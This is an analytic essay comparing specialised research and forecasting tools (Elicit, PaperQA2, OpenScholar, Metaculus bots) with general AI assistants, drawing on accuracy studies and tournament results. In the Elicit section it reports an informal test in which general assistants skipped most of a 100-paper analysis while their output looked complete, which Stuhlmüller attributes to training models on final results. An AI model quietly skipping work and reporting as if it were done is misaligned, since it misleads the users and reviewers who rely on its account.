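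But epistemic tools depend less on AI companies than iPhone apps depend on Apple. An app maker needs Apple's store to reach iPhone users, while the team behind an epistemic tool can put it on its own website and can often switch to another company's model.

The evidence from AI is recent and less direct. Early in 2026 Anthropic released legal, sales, marketing and data plug-ins for Cowork, an agent that works with a user's own files. According to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*, an index of large American software companies lost nearly 5%, or $830 billion, in a week. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell 18% in one day. Fortune (2026) described the worry as being about cheaper and more capable alternatives for parts of these companies' work.

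Share prices reflect what investors expect, which may be wrong, and don't measure whether lawyers ended up with better research. A company's share price also doesn't always fall when a new product overlaps with its own. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) tracked 31 listed firms around news of Anthropic's agents. Around February 24, the eight that sold services for old computer systems had returns close to normal on average, while the sixteen financial firms that relied on such systems did worse, though eight firms are too few to support a firm conclusion.

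Two studies of start-ups use better data, but they measure exposure to generative AI rather than to a competing product. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares American start-ups by how much of their work generative AI could do when ChatGPT came out. The more exposed ones cut staff within two quarters, mostly in junior roles, but they also became more productive, grew faster and moved through funding rounds more quickly. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) finds 20% more new start-ups in the more exposed industries, with a growing share offering new AI products. The nearest substitute for a small epistemic tool may therefore be another start-up's product rather than ChatGPT, which makes it more likely that the tool's users would have found something as good without it.

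### Commercial loss and loss of impact

A nonprofit may count a good copy of its tool as a success. Most of the platform studies measure what happens to the smaller firms, so they are better evidence about commercial loss than about loss of impact.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant copies a tool's main feature and 1,500 of the tool's 2,000 users leave. If the copy is just as good for those 1,500, they are no worse off, even though the team has lost three quarters of its audience. But if the team then shuts down, the other 500 users lose something the assistant does not offer, such as searching a specialised archive. They would go without it every month after that, and their loss would not appear in the assistant's usage figures.

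A team can also do harm by giving up too early. If it closes its tool in January on hearing that a frontier developer is working on the same feature, and the feature doesn't arrive until September, 2,000 people with no equal alternative go without for eight months, a loss of 16,000 user-months. The developers Wen and Zhu studied reacted more mildly to the threat of Google's entry, by neglecting their apps and raising prices, but their users were still worse off before Google had offered them anything in return. Moving on does make sense once the copy works. If the engineers then build something that no large company is working on, being copied has freed them to do more good than defending the first tool would have.

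## Research assistants and literature review

The company behind Elicit has kept launching products for more than three years, while general-purpose assistants have begun to do what some of its older ones did. Literature review tools are also unusually easy to test, because researchers have published thousands of careful reviews that anyone can compare with a tool's work.

### From Ought's experiment to drug companies

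Ought, the nonprofit laboratory that Elicit grew out of, wanted to check how AI systems reach their conclusions, which Elicit's founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, call process supervision. Developers usually reward a model for a good final answer. Under process supervision, they also look at the steps, such as which papers the model read, why it chose them and what it did with them. Stuhlmüller explained why this is useful in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. When a model reports that no paper refutes a claim, there is no short proof, so the user can only believe the report if the model searched in a way that would have found such a paper.

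By April 2023, Elicit was a free website that already produced tables of papers. In *Elicit*, a review for health librarians, Kung (2023) described these tables and noted that the search could find relevant papers even when they used different words from the question. The tool worked best on questions of the form "does x affect y?"

In September 2023 Elicit left Ought and became a public benefit corporation with $9 million from investors. Ought kept a stake and argued that Elicit would serve the nonprofit's mission better as an independent company that could raise money and grow, according to Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising $9M in seed funding*. The following month Elicit described its two contributions to AI safety as strengthening people's reasoning and pioneering process supervision.

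Elicit's main new product of 2024 was Notebooks, which put search, summaries and tables on one page. In February 2025 it launched two larger products. Systematic Review took a user from search to extracted data, and Reports wrote research overviews automatically. That month Elicit also raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, reported that more than 400,000 researchers used it each month, and promised to expand beyond academic work. OpenAI had released Deep Research, a very strong rival, a few weeks before, although the investors had probably agreed the terms by then.

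Later in 2025 Elicit added alerts about new papers, a search of 545,000 registered clinical trials, keyword search and a research agent. In 2026 the launches listed on its blog shifted toward serving other software. In March the company opened an API that lets other software search its 138 million papers and generate reports. In July it added a server that lets other companies' AI agents call Elicit as a tool. Researchers could then use Elicit from within a general-purpose assistant, which makes the assistant a possible sales channel as well as a rival.

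Drug companies are now Elicit's most important customers. Its investor update, *What's going on in AI?* (2026), reports enterprise agreements with about 30% of the top 20 pharmaceutical companies, and the later podcast puts the number at seven. The best fit so far has been health economics, where companies use trials, health records and indirect comparisons with other treatments to estimate a drug's cost-effectiveness. Elicit chose this work partly because its results are hard to verify.

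### What the assistants absorbed and what the founders think is left

For quick questions and loose exploration, Byun describes Elicit's aim as "getting to parity" with the general models. The large group of academics who want a fast overview with citations can now get one from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Elicit released its automatic reports on February 26, 2025, after Deep Research came out. Elicit was ahead in the simpler job of finding papers and tabulating them, which it had offered free almost two years earlier.

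The remaining advantage, in Byun's words, is "trust at scale". Stuhlmüller described an informal test in which the team asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the team asked how many they had really analysed, Claude and ChatGPT replied that they had not done all 100. Stuhlmüller attributes this to developers training models on results, which lets a model skip work as long as the report looks complete.

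Elicit's solution is a small programming language. The model writes a short program in it, for example one that screens every paper in a list and then extracts the dose from those that pass. Ordinary software runs the program, so the 9,999th paper goes through the same steps as the fifth. The model still decides what the program should do, so better models can write better programs.

Byun said that no other model can guarantee this, but a general agent that writes code can also write a loop that sends each paper to a model. Stuhlmüller noted that Anthropic had recently launched a feature for workflows with similar properties. Elicit may therefore be selling mainly a process that general assistants can follow but don't unless someone insists, along with a collection of papers and a record that an auditor can inspect. Stuhlmüller expects general models to keep struggling for a while with questions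 whose answers are hard to check, but said such predictions are hard to make.

### Search

A systematic review tries to find every study relevant to a question, using a method that another team could repeat. The reviewers search several databases, screen the results for relevance, extract data from the studies that pass, combine the findings and check that each statement matches its source. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, cite estimates that an average review takes 67 weeks and costs more than $140,000. Cochrane, an international network of health researchers, publishes many of the most careful reviews.

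In May 2026 Elicit announced scores of 95% for search, 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full papers and 96% for extraction "across 994 Cochrane reviews". These are the company's own figures. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, which Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues presented at a conference in November, reports matching results and describes the tests. Four of the eight authors work for Elicit and the other four for Pfizer. The search test used 888 reviews, but the later steps used 108, 74 and 28, so the figure of 994 mostly describes the search.

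For that test, Tang and colleagues used the title of each Cochrane review as a query and measured what share of the studies in the finished review came back, which averaged 95%. They counted only studies with a digital object identifier, the permanent code that publishers give to articles, so the test left out some of the reports that are hardest to find.

An independent test gave a much lower figure. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) put the questions from four recent reviews, on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction, to the paid version of Elicit in February and March 2025. Elicit ended up with 39.5% of the relevant studies on average, ranging from 25.5% to 69.2%, while the original searches had found 94.5%. Of the papers Elicit included, 42% belonged in the review, compared with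 7.6% of those the human teams had to screen. Elicit also found 11 relevant studies that the original teams had missed.

Lau and Golder counted the relevant studies that Elicit missed at each stage. The four reviews had 206 relevant studies between them, and Elicit's search placed 115 of these among the 500 papers it returned. Its screening then excluded 34 of the 115. Of the 91 that the search missed, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit searches, so Elicit had access to most of them but ranked them too low.

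Some of the gap between 95% and 39.5% probably comes from newer software. The version that Lau and Golder used stopped at 500 papers, while Elicit now gathers up to 40,000 and searches by keyword as well as by meaning. Some of the gap comes from the choice of reviews. Two of the four were broad surveys of a field, which are harder to search for than a narrow Cochrane question about one treatment. But the two Cochrane reviews scored only 69.2% and 35.6%, so the choice of reviews cannot explain the whole gap. Anyone could easily check how much the newer software helps by repeating Lau and Golder's four searches on the current version.

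General-purpose assistants have improved at search too. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) compared free versions of ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus and Scite with PubMed, the standard medical database. They searched for four topics in cardiac pacing between August 2025 and January 2026 and took up to ten papers per query. Three specialists rated every paper without knowing which tool had found it, and judged 90% of ChatGPT's papers relevant and 20% of Scite's, with Elicit, Consensus and PubMed in between. ChatGPT also returned the most papers from the specialists' list of key references.

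This test favours tools that return a short list of good papers, which is what a busy doctor wants, but a systematic review needs every relevant paper. When Di Febo and colleagues asked ChatGPT for as many studies as four published reviews had included, it found 25 of the reviews' 59 studies. Ten of the references it gave, all from the later part of long lists, did not exist. So the free version of ChatGPT did better than specialised tools on the quick search, but on the exhaustive one it did about as badly as Elicit did in Lau and Golder's test. The two exhaustive tests covered different topics, and neither used the best product now on sale.

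In July 2026, Elicit reported that on a benchmark called BioASQ, its search retrieved more of the papers biomedical experts rely on than five other search systems did.

### Screening

A screening tool can discard a relevant study, which damages the review, or keep an irrelevant one, which wastes a reviewer's time. Sensitivity is the share of relevant papers a tool keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant ones it rejects. Tang and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 92.5% on abstracts, and 99.5% and 70.1% on full papers. For comparison, Elicit reports 98% and 69% for two people screening abstracts together.

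Relevant papers can be much rarer in a real review than in Tang and colleagues' test, where 931 of the 6,093 abstracts, or about 15%, were relevant. The human team behind the breast reconstruction review had to find 41 papers among 6,308. At the accuracy Tang and colleagues measured, Elicit would keep about 40 of the 41, along with about 470 irrelevant papers. Its full-text screening would then cut the 470 to about 140. Someone would still have to read those, but that is much less work than reading 6,308 abstracts.

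Lau and Golder's results are worse here as well. Elicit discarded 34 of 115 relevant papers, a sensitivity of about 70%. One study met every criterion but scored 4.8, and the software had set the cut-off to accept only scores above 4.8. In another review, Elicit kept nine studies from before 2015, although the instructions ruled them out. The company released new screening models in May 2026, so the two sets of figures describe different software.

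There is less evidence on general-purpose assistants at this step. *Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 overview for medical researchers, describes a test on radiology abstracts in which ordinary language models rejected irrelevant papers well but varied in how many relevant ones they kept. For a systematic review, keeping the relevant papers matters more. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review from October 2026, cites recent evaluations in which language models wrote usable search commands but could not search or screen reliably enough on their own.

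### Extraction

Data extraction was Elicit's original speciality and is the step that independent researchers have examined most. In July 2024, Helms Andersen and colleagues gave Elicit and ChatGPT the same 30 articles and asked for the study design, the population and the main outcome. They compared the answers with data that two people had extracted separately. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method* compared Elicit with ChatPDF, a chatbot for reading documents, on reviews about glaucoma. For *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, researchers used Elicit for first drafts in late 2025 and checked them by hand.

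| Test | Material | Elicit's result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues (Elicit and Pfizer staff) | 319 tasks from 28 Cochrane reviews | 95.6% accurate | Published Cochrane tables |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | 30 articles, 90 extractions per tool | 92% recall | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), 89% |
| *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method* | 1,274 answers on glaucoma | 51.4% accurate | ChatPDF, 60.3% |
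| *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets* | 15 studies | About 0.9% of fields differed | Human reviewers |

The results differ partly because the teams scored answers differently. The glaucoma test counted missing or vague answers against the tool, and these made up 36% of Elicit's total. Only 12.5% of its answers were wrong, slightly fewer than ChatPDF's. Helms Andersen and colleagues were more lenient and counted an answer missing one data point as a success. The diet team's 0.9% also looks less reassuring because the discrepancies affected 3 of the 15 studies. People checking a draft that is nearly all correct may also overlook an error.

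Accuracy depends more on the type of data than on the tool. Elicit and ChatGPT were both close to perfect on study design and population, but on the main outcome Elicit succeeded in 77% of cases and ChatGPT in 80%. Researchers combine outcome data to work out whether a treatment is effective. Tang and colleagues' test covered methods, participants and interventions but not outcomes, so the 95.6% figure does not apply to the hardest part of the job. Elicit also cites a randomized trial, still a preprint, in which 1.0% of its 5,100 data points were invented, about the same rate as for experienced human reviewers.

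*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* compared how Elicit and human reviewers extracted seven kinds of information from 20 clinical trials. The two partially agreed in 45.7% of cases. Elicit gave more detail in 29.3% and contradicted the human version in only 4.3%.

By the middle of 2024, ChatGPT was about as good as Elicit at reading an article that someone had already found. Helms Andersen and colleagues had to open a new ChatGPT chat to upload each paper, while Elicit took all 30 at once and returned a spreadsheet. This saves labour, but large companies can copy it. The two tools made an identical mistake only once. ChatGPT's other errors came mostly from running text and Elicit's mostly from tables, so a team that used both would have caught many of them.

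### Synthesis

Assistants caught up on drafting even faster. In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, researchers who study what the eye reveals about the rest of the body asked four deep research products to write a review article of their own field in early 2025. The tools were inconsistent about including the landmark papers, so the researchers had to supply a list of essential citations. *Deep Research Agents* describes OpenAI's draft as the best of the set and so readable that non-experts could hardly have told it from a human's. OpenAI's product was then in its first month, so a specialised company could not have kept much of a lead in writing smooth overviews.

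Elicit can synthesise up to 200 papers in one report, but some questions involve far more. Stuhlmüller described using it to research a friend's cancer and still having about 5,000 relevant papers after filtering. He doubts that a model could reason coherently about all of them at once, even if they fitted into its working memory. He said Elicit is therefore experimenting with explicit "world models", such as diagrams of a disease's mechanism or tables of treatments, which a model updates as it reads each paper and a person can inspect. Frontier developers have good reason to work on the same problem.

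### Citation checking

The last step is to check whether each source exists, and then whether it supports the sentence that cites it. In August and September 2024, 13 librarians asked six chat tools for articles on two medical topics. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) found no matching source for 81% of ChatGPT's distinct citations, compared with 40% for Claude and 0% for OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. The article appeared in October 2026, so its figures describe the products as they were about two years earlier.

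Di Febo and colleagues, testing about a year later, found no invented references in any list of up to ten. They attribute the improvement over older models to web search, which lets a model cite pages it has just retrieved. For everyday questions, this removes one of the best early reasons to choose a specialised tool over the assistants. Invented references still appear in long lists on new topics, where ChatGPT seems to have run out of real papers before reaching the number requested.

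Checking that a source supports a claim is harder than checking that the source exists, and it takes the reader time. Elicit links its tables to the source passages to shorten this work, which the company believes uses up much of the time that other AI tools save. Citations from the frontier companies' assistants often lead to a whole article, so the user has to find the relevant sentence. The developers could change this design if enough users complained.

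### PaperQA2 and OpenScholar

FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that builds AI for science, released PaperQA2 in September 2024. PaperQA2, which runs on models rented from other companies, searches for papers, has a model summarise each passage and score its relevance to the question, follows citations to further papers, and searches again with new terms if it has found too little.

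Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. When PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for people who had a PhD in biology or a related science or were studying for one. These people had about a week and full internet access, and were paid $3 to $12 per question. PaperQA2 declined to answer more than a fifth of the questions, so its score over the whole set, 66.0%, was level with their 67.7%. It also outperformed Perplexity and Elicit. Elicit was the only search-based tool tested that did not outperform frontier models without search on both measures.

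Skarlinski and colleagues then had PaperQA2 write 240 encyclopedia articles about human genes, at an average of $4.48 and eight minutes each. Experts who did not know which article each statement came from found that 13.5% of statements in the generated articles cited a source that did not support them, compared with 24.9% in the matching Wikipedia articles. OpenAI released Deep Research about five months later, bringing long, cited reports to far more people.

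The same study hints at why such a lead would be short. Accuracy fell when the team made PaperQA2 follow a fixed sequence of steps and rose when the model could decide to search again. Accuracy also depended heavily on which model did the summarising, and summaries from weak models made the answers worse. The strongest parts of the design were thus a capable model and the freedom to keep searching, and today's assistants have both.

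The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, and the University of Washington released OpenScholar in November 2024. It combines an open-weight model with a search over 45 million open-access papers. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) reported in *OpenScholar* that this small model outperformed GPT-4o by 5% and PaperQA2 by 7% in correctness. In their tests, GPT-4o made up between 78% and 90% of its citations. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, but by then GPT-4o's results were a poor indication of what scientists could get from ChatGPT.

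Both original comparisons used models from 2024, so they don't show how either system would fare against the strongest assistants of December 2026. The nearest evidence is Di Febo and colleagues' test, in which the free version of ChatGPT-5 with web search invented nothing in short lists and found more relevant papers than any specialised tool. That removes most of the advantage Asai and colleagues measured for OpenScholar over GPT-4o, at least for short answers. OpenScholar still has the advantage of public code, model and data.

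The Allen Institute's larger contribution may be Semantic Scholar, its free database of more than 200 million publications. Shiri (2026) notes in *Beyond search* that the research assistants Elicit, Consensus and Undermind all use it. Without it, each company would have had to assemble such an index before it could build a product.

### What Elicit changed

Elicit's best-supported contribution is that it gave researchers earlier access to a useful tool. Kung described its tables in April 2023, and 15 months later, in July 2024, Helms Andersen and colleagues found ChatGPT about as accurate at reading single articles. If Elicit averaged 100,000 users a month over that period, half of them would otherwise have found something as good, and its lead shrank steadily to zero, researchers gained 375,000 user-months of earlier access. If each user-month saved an hour, the total would be about 190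 years of full-time work. Only the dates in this calculation are real, but it suggests that the total benefit was substantial even though each user gained little.

Many people could use an alternative to Elicit, which weakens the case that it adds much. Consensus and Undermind draw on the same database, and any of these companies could rent the same models. Without Elicit, one of them would probably have built a similar table before long. Ought's early start still matters somewhat, because it was working on the problem before ChatGPT made the idea obvious to investors.

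Elicit may still be ahead on large reviews with strict rules. Drug companies can afford any assistant they like, and several pay for Elicit. Their choice is better evidence of a lead than a user count, but they are also paying for security, logging and support, which are little evidence of accuracy. A fair test would give a current general-purpose agent the same databases and written protocol as Elicit, then compare both with reviews published after the models were trained. If the agent did as well, the remaining reason to choose Elicit would be convenience.

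There is less evidence that others adopted its methods. Around 2021 Ought built a program for inspecting the steps in a chain of model calls. Byun believes it was probably the first of its kind, and such programs have since become common. Anthropic's workflows resemble Elicit's approach, in which a model writes a program that ordinary software then runs. But anyone who runs long jobs soon notices that models skip work, and a fixed program is the natural solution, so the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

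Ought originally wanted to apply its idea to training. Stuhlmüller guesses that frontier developers reward the final output, sometimes for looking like expert reasoning, and do little to evaluate the process behind it. Elicit now runs its own process on top of models trained this way. Ought's idea has survived as a product feature but has had little visible effect on how companies train models.

Elicit has not yet contributed to its founders' larger purpose, which is to improve the reasoning behind the decisions that will determine how the arrival of powerful AI turns out, and it may never do so. The company acknowledges in an investor update that health economics is not the most central field for that purpose, and that much of the work is persuading authorities that a drug is worthwhile. It plans to use the income and methods from this work to move into policy and government. The same update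 gives 2030 as a median forecast for when AI will match human researchers at AI research, which leaves few years for a company still establishing itself in its first industry.

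## Forecasting tools and the lead that scaffolding buys

Forecasts are easier to check than literature reviews, so AI forecasters, or bots, can be compared in tournaments. Metaculus, a public benefit corporation that runs a forecasting website, has held such tournaments since 2024. It also enters its own bots, each little more than another company's model with a short prompt. The gap in performance between these and the more elaborate bots shows fairly directly how much scaffolding adds.

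### How a forecast gets its score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Researchers average the score over many questions and sometimes convert the average into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), which is 100 for a perfect forecaster and 50 for someone who always answers 50%.

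Brier averages are hard to compare when the questions differ, because some questions are easier than others. Metaculus therefore relies on a peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question:

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln pⱼ)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the pⱼ are the probabilities the others gave it. If a bot gave 60% to an event that happened and its two rivals gave 40% and 50%, its peer score is about 29. Everyone's scores on a question add up to zero.

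The gap between two forecasters who answer the same questions hardly depends on who else takes part. A gap of 8 points means one of them gave the actual outcome about 8% more probability, for example 65% instead of 60%. Because the score is logarithmic, confident mistakes lower it sharply. A bot that gives 1% to something that happens scores 230 points lower on that question than one that gave it 10%, which lowers its average by 0.8 points over a season of 297 questions.

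### A thirty-line prompt against specialised bots

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, published in September 2026, describes a tournament that ran from January to April. It had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes, so the bots had to run unattended.

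Metaculus ran more than 60 of the bots itself, almost all with the same prompt but different models. These bots search the internet and pass the results to the model, along with about 30 lines of instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer might come about. Each bot collects five forecasts this way and submits a combination.

| Tournament | Best simple house bot | Model | Bots entered |
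|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th | GPT-4o | 55 |
| Q4 2024 | 6th | o1-preview | 44 |
| Q1 2025 | 1st | o1 | 45 |
| Q2 2025 | 2nd | o3 | 96 |
| Fall 2025 | 14th | – | 134 |
| Spring 2026 | 18th | GPT-5.1 | 173 |

In fall 2025, a house bot with a more elaborate search reached 10th place. In spring 2026, no house bot made the top ten.

For the first year, the model mattered far more than anything a team built around it. After Q2 2025, Metaculus compared each outside bot with the house bot that used the same model and found few that did better. The winner, written by the hobbyist Panshul42, was only about 2 points per question ahead of the o3 house bot, a gap that could easily be luck. The clearest exception was TomL2bot, which beat the Gemini 2.5 Pro house bot by about 5 points. Its author had written the house prompt while working at Metaculus. Old models also lost ground quickly. The GPT-4o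 house bot fell from 4th place to 82nd of 96 in four quarters, though ranks are a rough guide when the field keeps changing.

One reason for the early pattern is that most entrants in Q2 2025 did not use o3 because of its cost, so the house bot had a better model than most of its competitors. By fall 2025, 34 of 39 bot makers who answered a survey were using a frontier model, and that advantage had gone. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) concluded that scaffolding choices make a much larger difference when everyone has a frontier model. The models had also become better at using tools, so there was more to gain from providing them.

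### Six to twelve months of model progress

In fall 2025 the five best bots beat their simple-prompt baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. Frontier models running the simple prompt improve by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would need about 6 months to close a 5-point lead (5 ÷ 0.9) and 12 months to close an 11-point lead (11 ÷ 0.9).

Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that scaffolding a good model gives a lead of around nine months. For a team that builds its scaffold once and never updates it, this lead is the interval between a and b in the impact formula.

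The estimate is probably too high for a typical winner, because some of the top five bots in a tournament will have been lucky. In spring 2026 the 95% interval around a leading bot's average was about 8.5 points wide. If 30 equally good bots entered a tournament that noisy, the five luckiest would finish about 3 points above their true level. Subtracting 3 points from the lead leaves 2 to 8 points, or roughly two to nine months.

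Luck can't explain all of it, though. Seven outside bots were in the top ten on the bot-only questions of Q2 2025, and three of them (manticAI, pgodzinai and CumulativeBot) finished in the top ten again in spring 2026. By chance alone, fewer than one of the seven would be expected to repeat.

Most scaffolds don't produce a lead. Of the 111 outside bots in spring 2026, 17 finished above the best house bot and 94 finished below it. Some of the 94 were better than their rank suggests, because the ranking adds up points and so penalises bots that skip questions. FutureSearch came 41st after answering only 51 questions, although its average would have put it in the top five. The best house bot was also a high bar, since it was the top one of more than 60 and may have been partly lucky. Even so, a funder who backs a new forecasting team should expect a result closer to the middle of the field than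 to the top five.

Part of the winners' lead also comes from spending more on computation. Prize winners in fall 2025 made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the other respondents. The house bots give an idea of how much extra computation can add by itself. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 scored 6.8 points more on its high reasoning setting than on its standard setting, with the same prompt and the same news. The higher setting scored better in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested. At 0.9 points a month, the 6.8 points equal more than seven months of progress, and anyone with access to the model can change the setting.

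However, a nine-month lead can last longer than nine months, because a team can move its scaffold to a new model on the day of release and keep its lead for as long as the scaffold improves each new model's forecasts. The house bots fell from 14th to 18th even as their underlying models improved, which suggests that the lead is not shrinking. But Metaculus keeps its bots unchanged for a whole season and lets outside teams upgrade. The best house bot in spring used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside bots in the survey used GPT-5.4, so some of the apparent benefit of scaffolding came from newer models.

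It is also unclear which parts of a scaffold improve forecasts. In fall 2025, bots that drew on more research sources scored higher, with a correlation of 0.42, and among prize winners, those that capped their most extreme probabilities did better. When Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* repeated the survey in spring 2026, the correlation for research sources fell to 0.19 and the one for capping to about zero. Of 33 features, four were significantly associated with performance when tested individually, but none were after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest of the four was using GPT-5.4. Spending more per question was only weakly associated with the score. There is not yet a reliable method that a new team or a rival could easily copy.

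The house bot searches once and writes its answer, while ChatGPT, which is already available to the public, can search repeatedly, open pages and work on a question for half an hour. A specialised forecaster's lead over a general-purpose assistant is therefore probably smaller than its lead over the house bot.

### What search and structure add

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, used a baseline much closer to an assistant: an ordinary agent that searches the web and reads as often as it sees fit, then gives a probability. They noticed that such agents discuss the evidence in prose and then add a number that isn't calculated from it.

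Their scaffold, AuditForecast, makes the agent calculate. The agent begins by looking for a quantitative model that suits the question. For a question about whether a share price will pass a threshold, this might be a formula based on how much the price usually moves. That gives a base probability, p₀. The agent then looks for developments that the formula leaves out, checks that none of them duplicates another, and gives each one a multiplier. Ordinary arithmetic does the rest:

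odds = p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀) × (multiplier 1) × (multiplier 2) × …

p = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Suppose the base probability is 30%, which is odds of 0.43. One piece of news multiplies the odds by 1.5 and another multiplies them by 0.8. The new odds are 0.43 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.51, so the forecast is 34%.

Cao and colleagues tested this on questions that resolved in April and May 2026 on Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where people bet money on events. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better. The last column is the score of the market price when the agent made its forecast.

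| Model | Market | Ordinary agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.117 |

The scaffold reduced the error of all three models by between 8% and 24%, which supports the idea that a team can reuse a scaffold from one model to the next. On Polymarket, though not on Kalshi, it also made the small GPT-5.4-mini more accurate than the full GPT-5.4 with the ordinary agent. The gains varied by subject. GPT-5.4's score improved from 0.160 to 0.126 on Polymarket's cryptocurrency questions, but on sport it stayed close to 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

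AuditForecast also beat three deep research agents on 142 Polymarket questions, at a lower cost per question. Two were OpenAI products built on o3 and o4-mini, which are much older than GPT-5.4, so beating them proves little. The third was an open-source agent that ran on GPT-5.4. When Cao and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, the score got slightly worse each time, but they tested this on only 37 events.

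AuditForecast is a set of published instructions, which helps the public but makes a lead hard to keep. A developer could build the same steps into an assistant, and a user could get some of the benefit by asking ChatGPT to estimate a base probability before it reads the news.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, studied search by itself. They wrote 287 questions dated July 1, 2026, whose outcomes they could already check, and let agents read only material published before that date. To enforce this, a separate model screened every live web page and withheld 16% of about 300,000. Some leakage is still possible, partly because the writers could see the outcomes of some questions as they wrote them. But no model scored above 55 on the Brier Index without search, so the models did not seem to know the answers from training.

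Search improved all eight models tested with it, by an average of 3.4 points on the Brier Index. Models that read more pages tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.83), while accuracy without search had little relation to the gain. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without tools, read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most and gained the most, which brought them level with the best proprietary models. Eight models are a small sample, but the result suggests that scaffolding that just makes a model keep reading can produce a useful lead. A developer could remove that lead by training its model to read more.

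AuditForecast's base probabilities were more accurate when it chose its formula before searching, even though it then made 12 searches per question instead of 24. This comparison also used the 37 events.

Forecasting agents still have plenty of room to improve. Wang and colleagues' best agents had only about 31% less squared error than answering 50% to every question would give, and on about a quarter of the questions the agents did worse on average than that baseline. They believed unofficial reports over newer official statements, followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

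### Bots against professionals

In most of its tournaments, Metaculus also pays ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, to answer about a hundred of the same questions. They have two or three days for each question and can read and comment on one another's forecasts, but the bots can't see their work. Metaculus compares their combined forecast with that of ten top bots. It picks those bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the choice.

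The bot team scored −11.3 against the professionals in Q3 2024, then −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the next three quarters. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Metaculus did not run this comparison in fall 2025. In spring 2026 the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

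If better models add 0.9 points a month, they would account for about 8 of the 19 points the bots gained between Q2 2025 and spring 2026. Better scaffolding may account for much of the rest, but part of the change could be noise or a different mix of questions. Multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had done worst, made up 17 of the 93 shared questions in Q2 2025 and 9 of the 99 in spring 2026.

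The latest results, which Wilson (2026) reported on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, were almost a tie, with the professionals beating the bot team by 0.26 points. The professionals did better against the bots as individuals than as a team. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten.

Much of the bots' strength comes from combining forecasts. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Combining every bot doesn't work, because the weak ones make the forecast worse. The summer team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

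Humans and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Preseen, an AI forecasting company, finished third in spring 2026 behind two humans. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen and had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so the order at the top depends a lot on luck.

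### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

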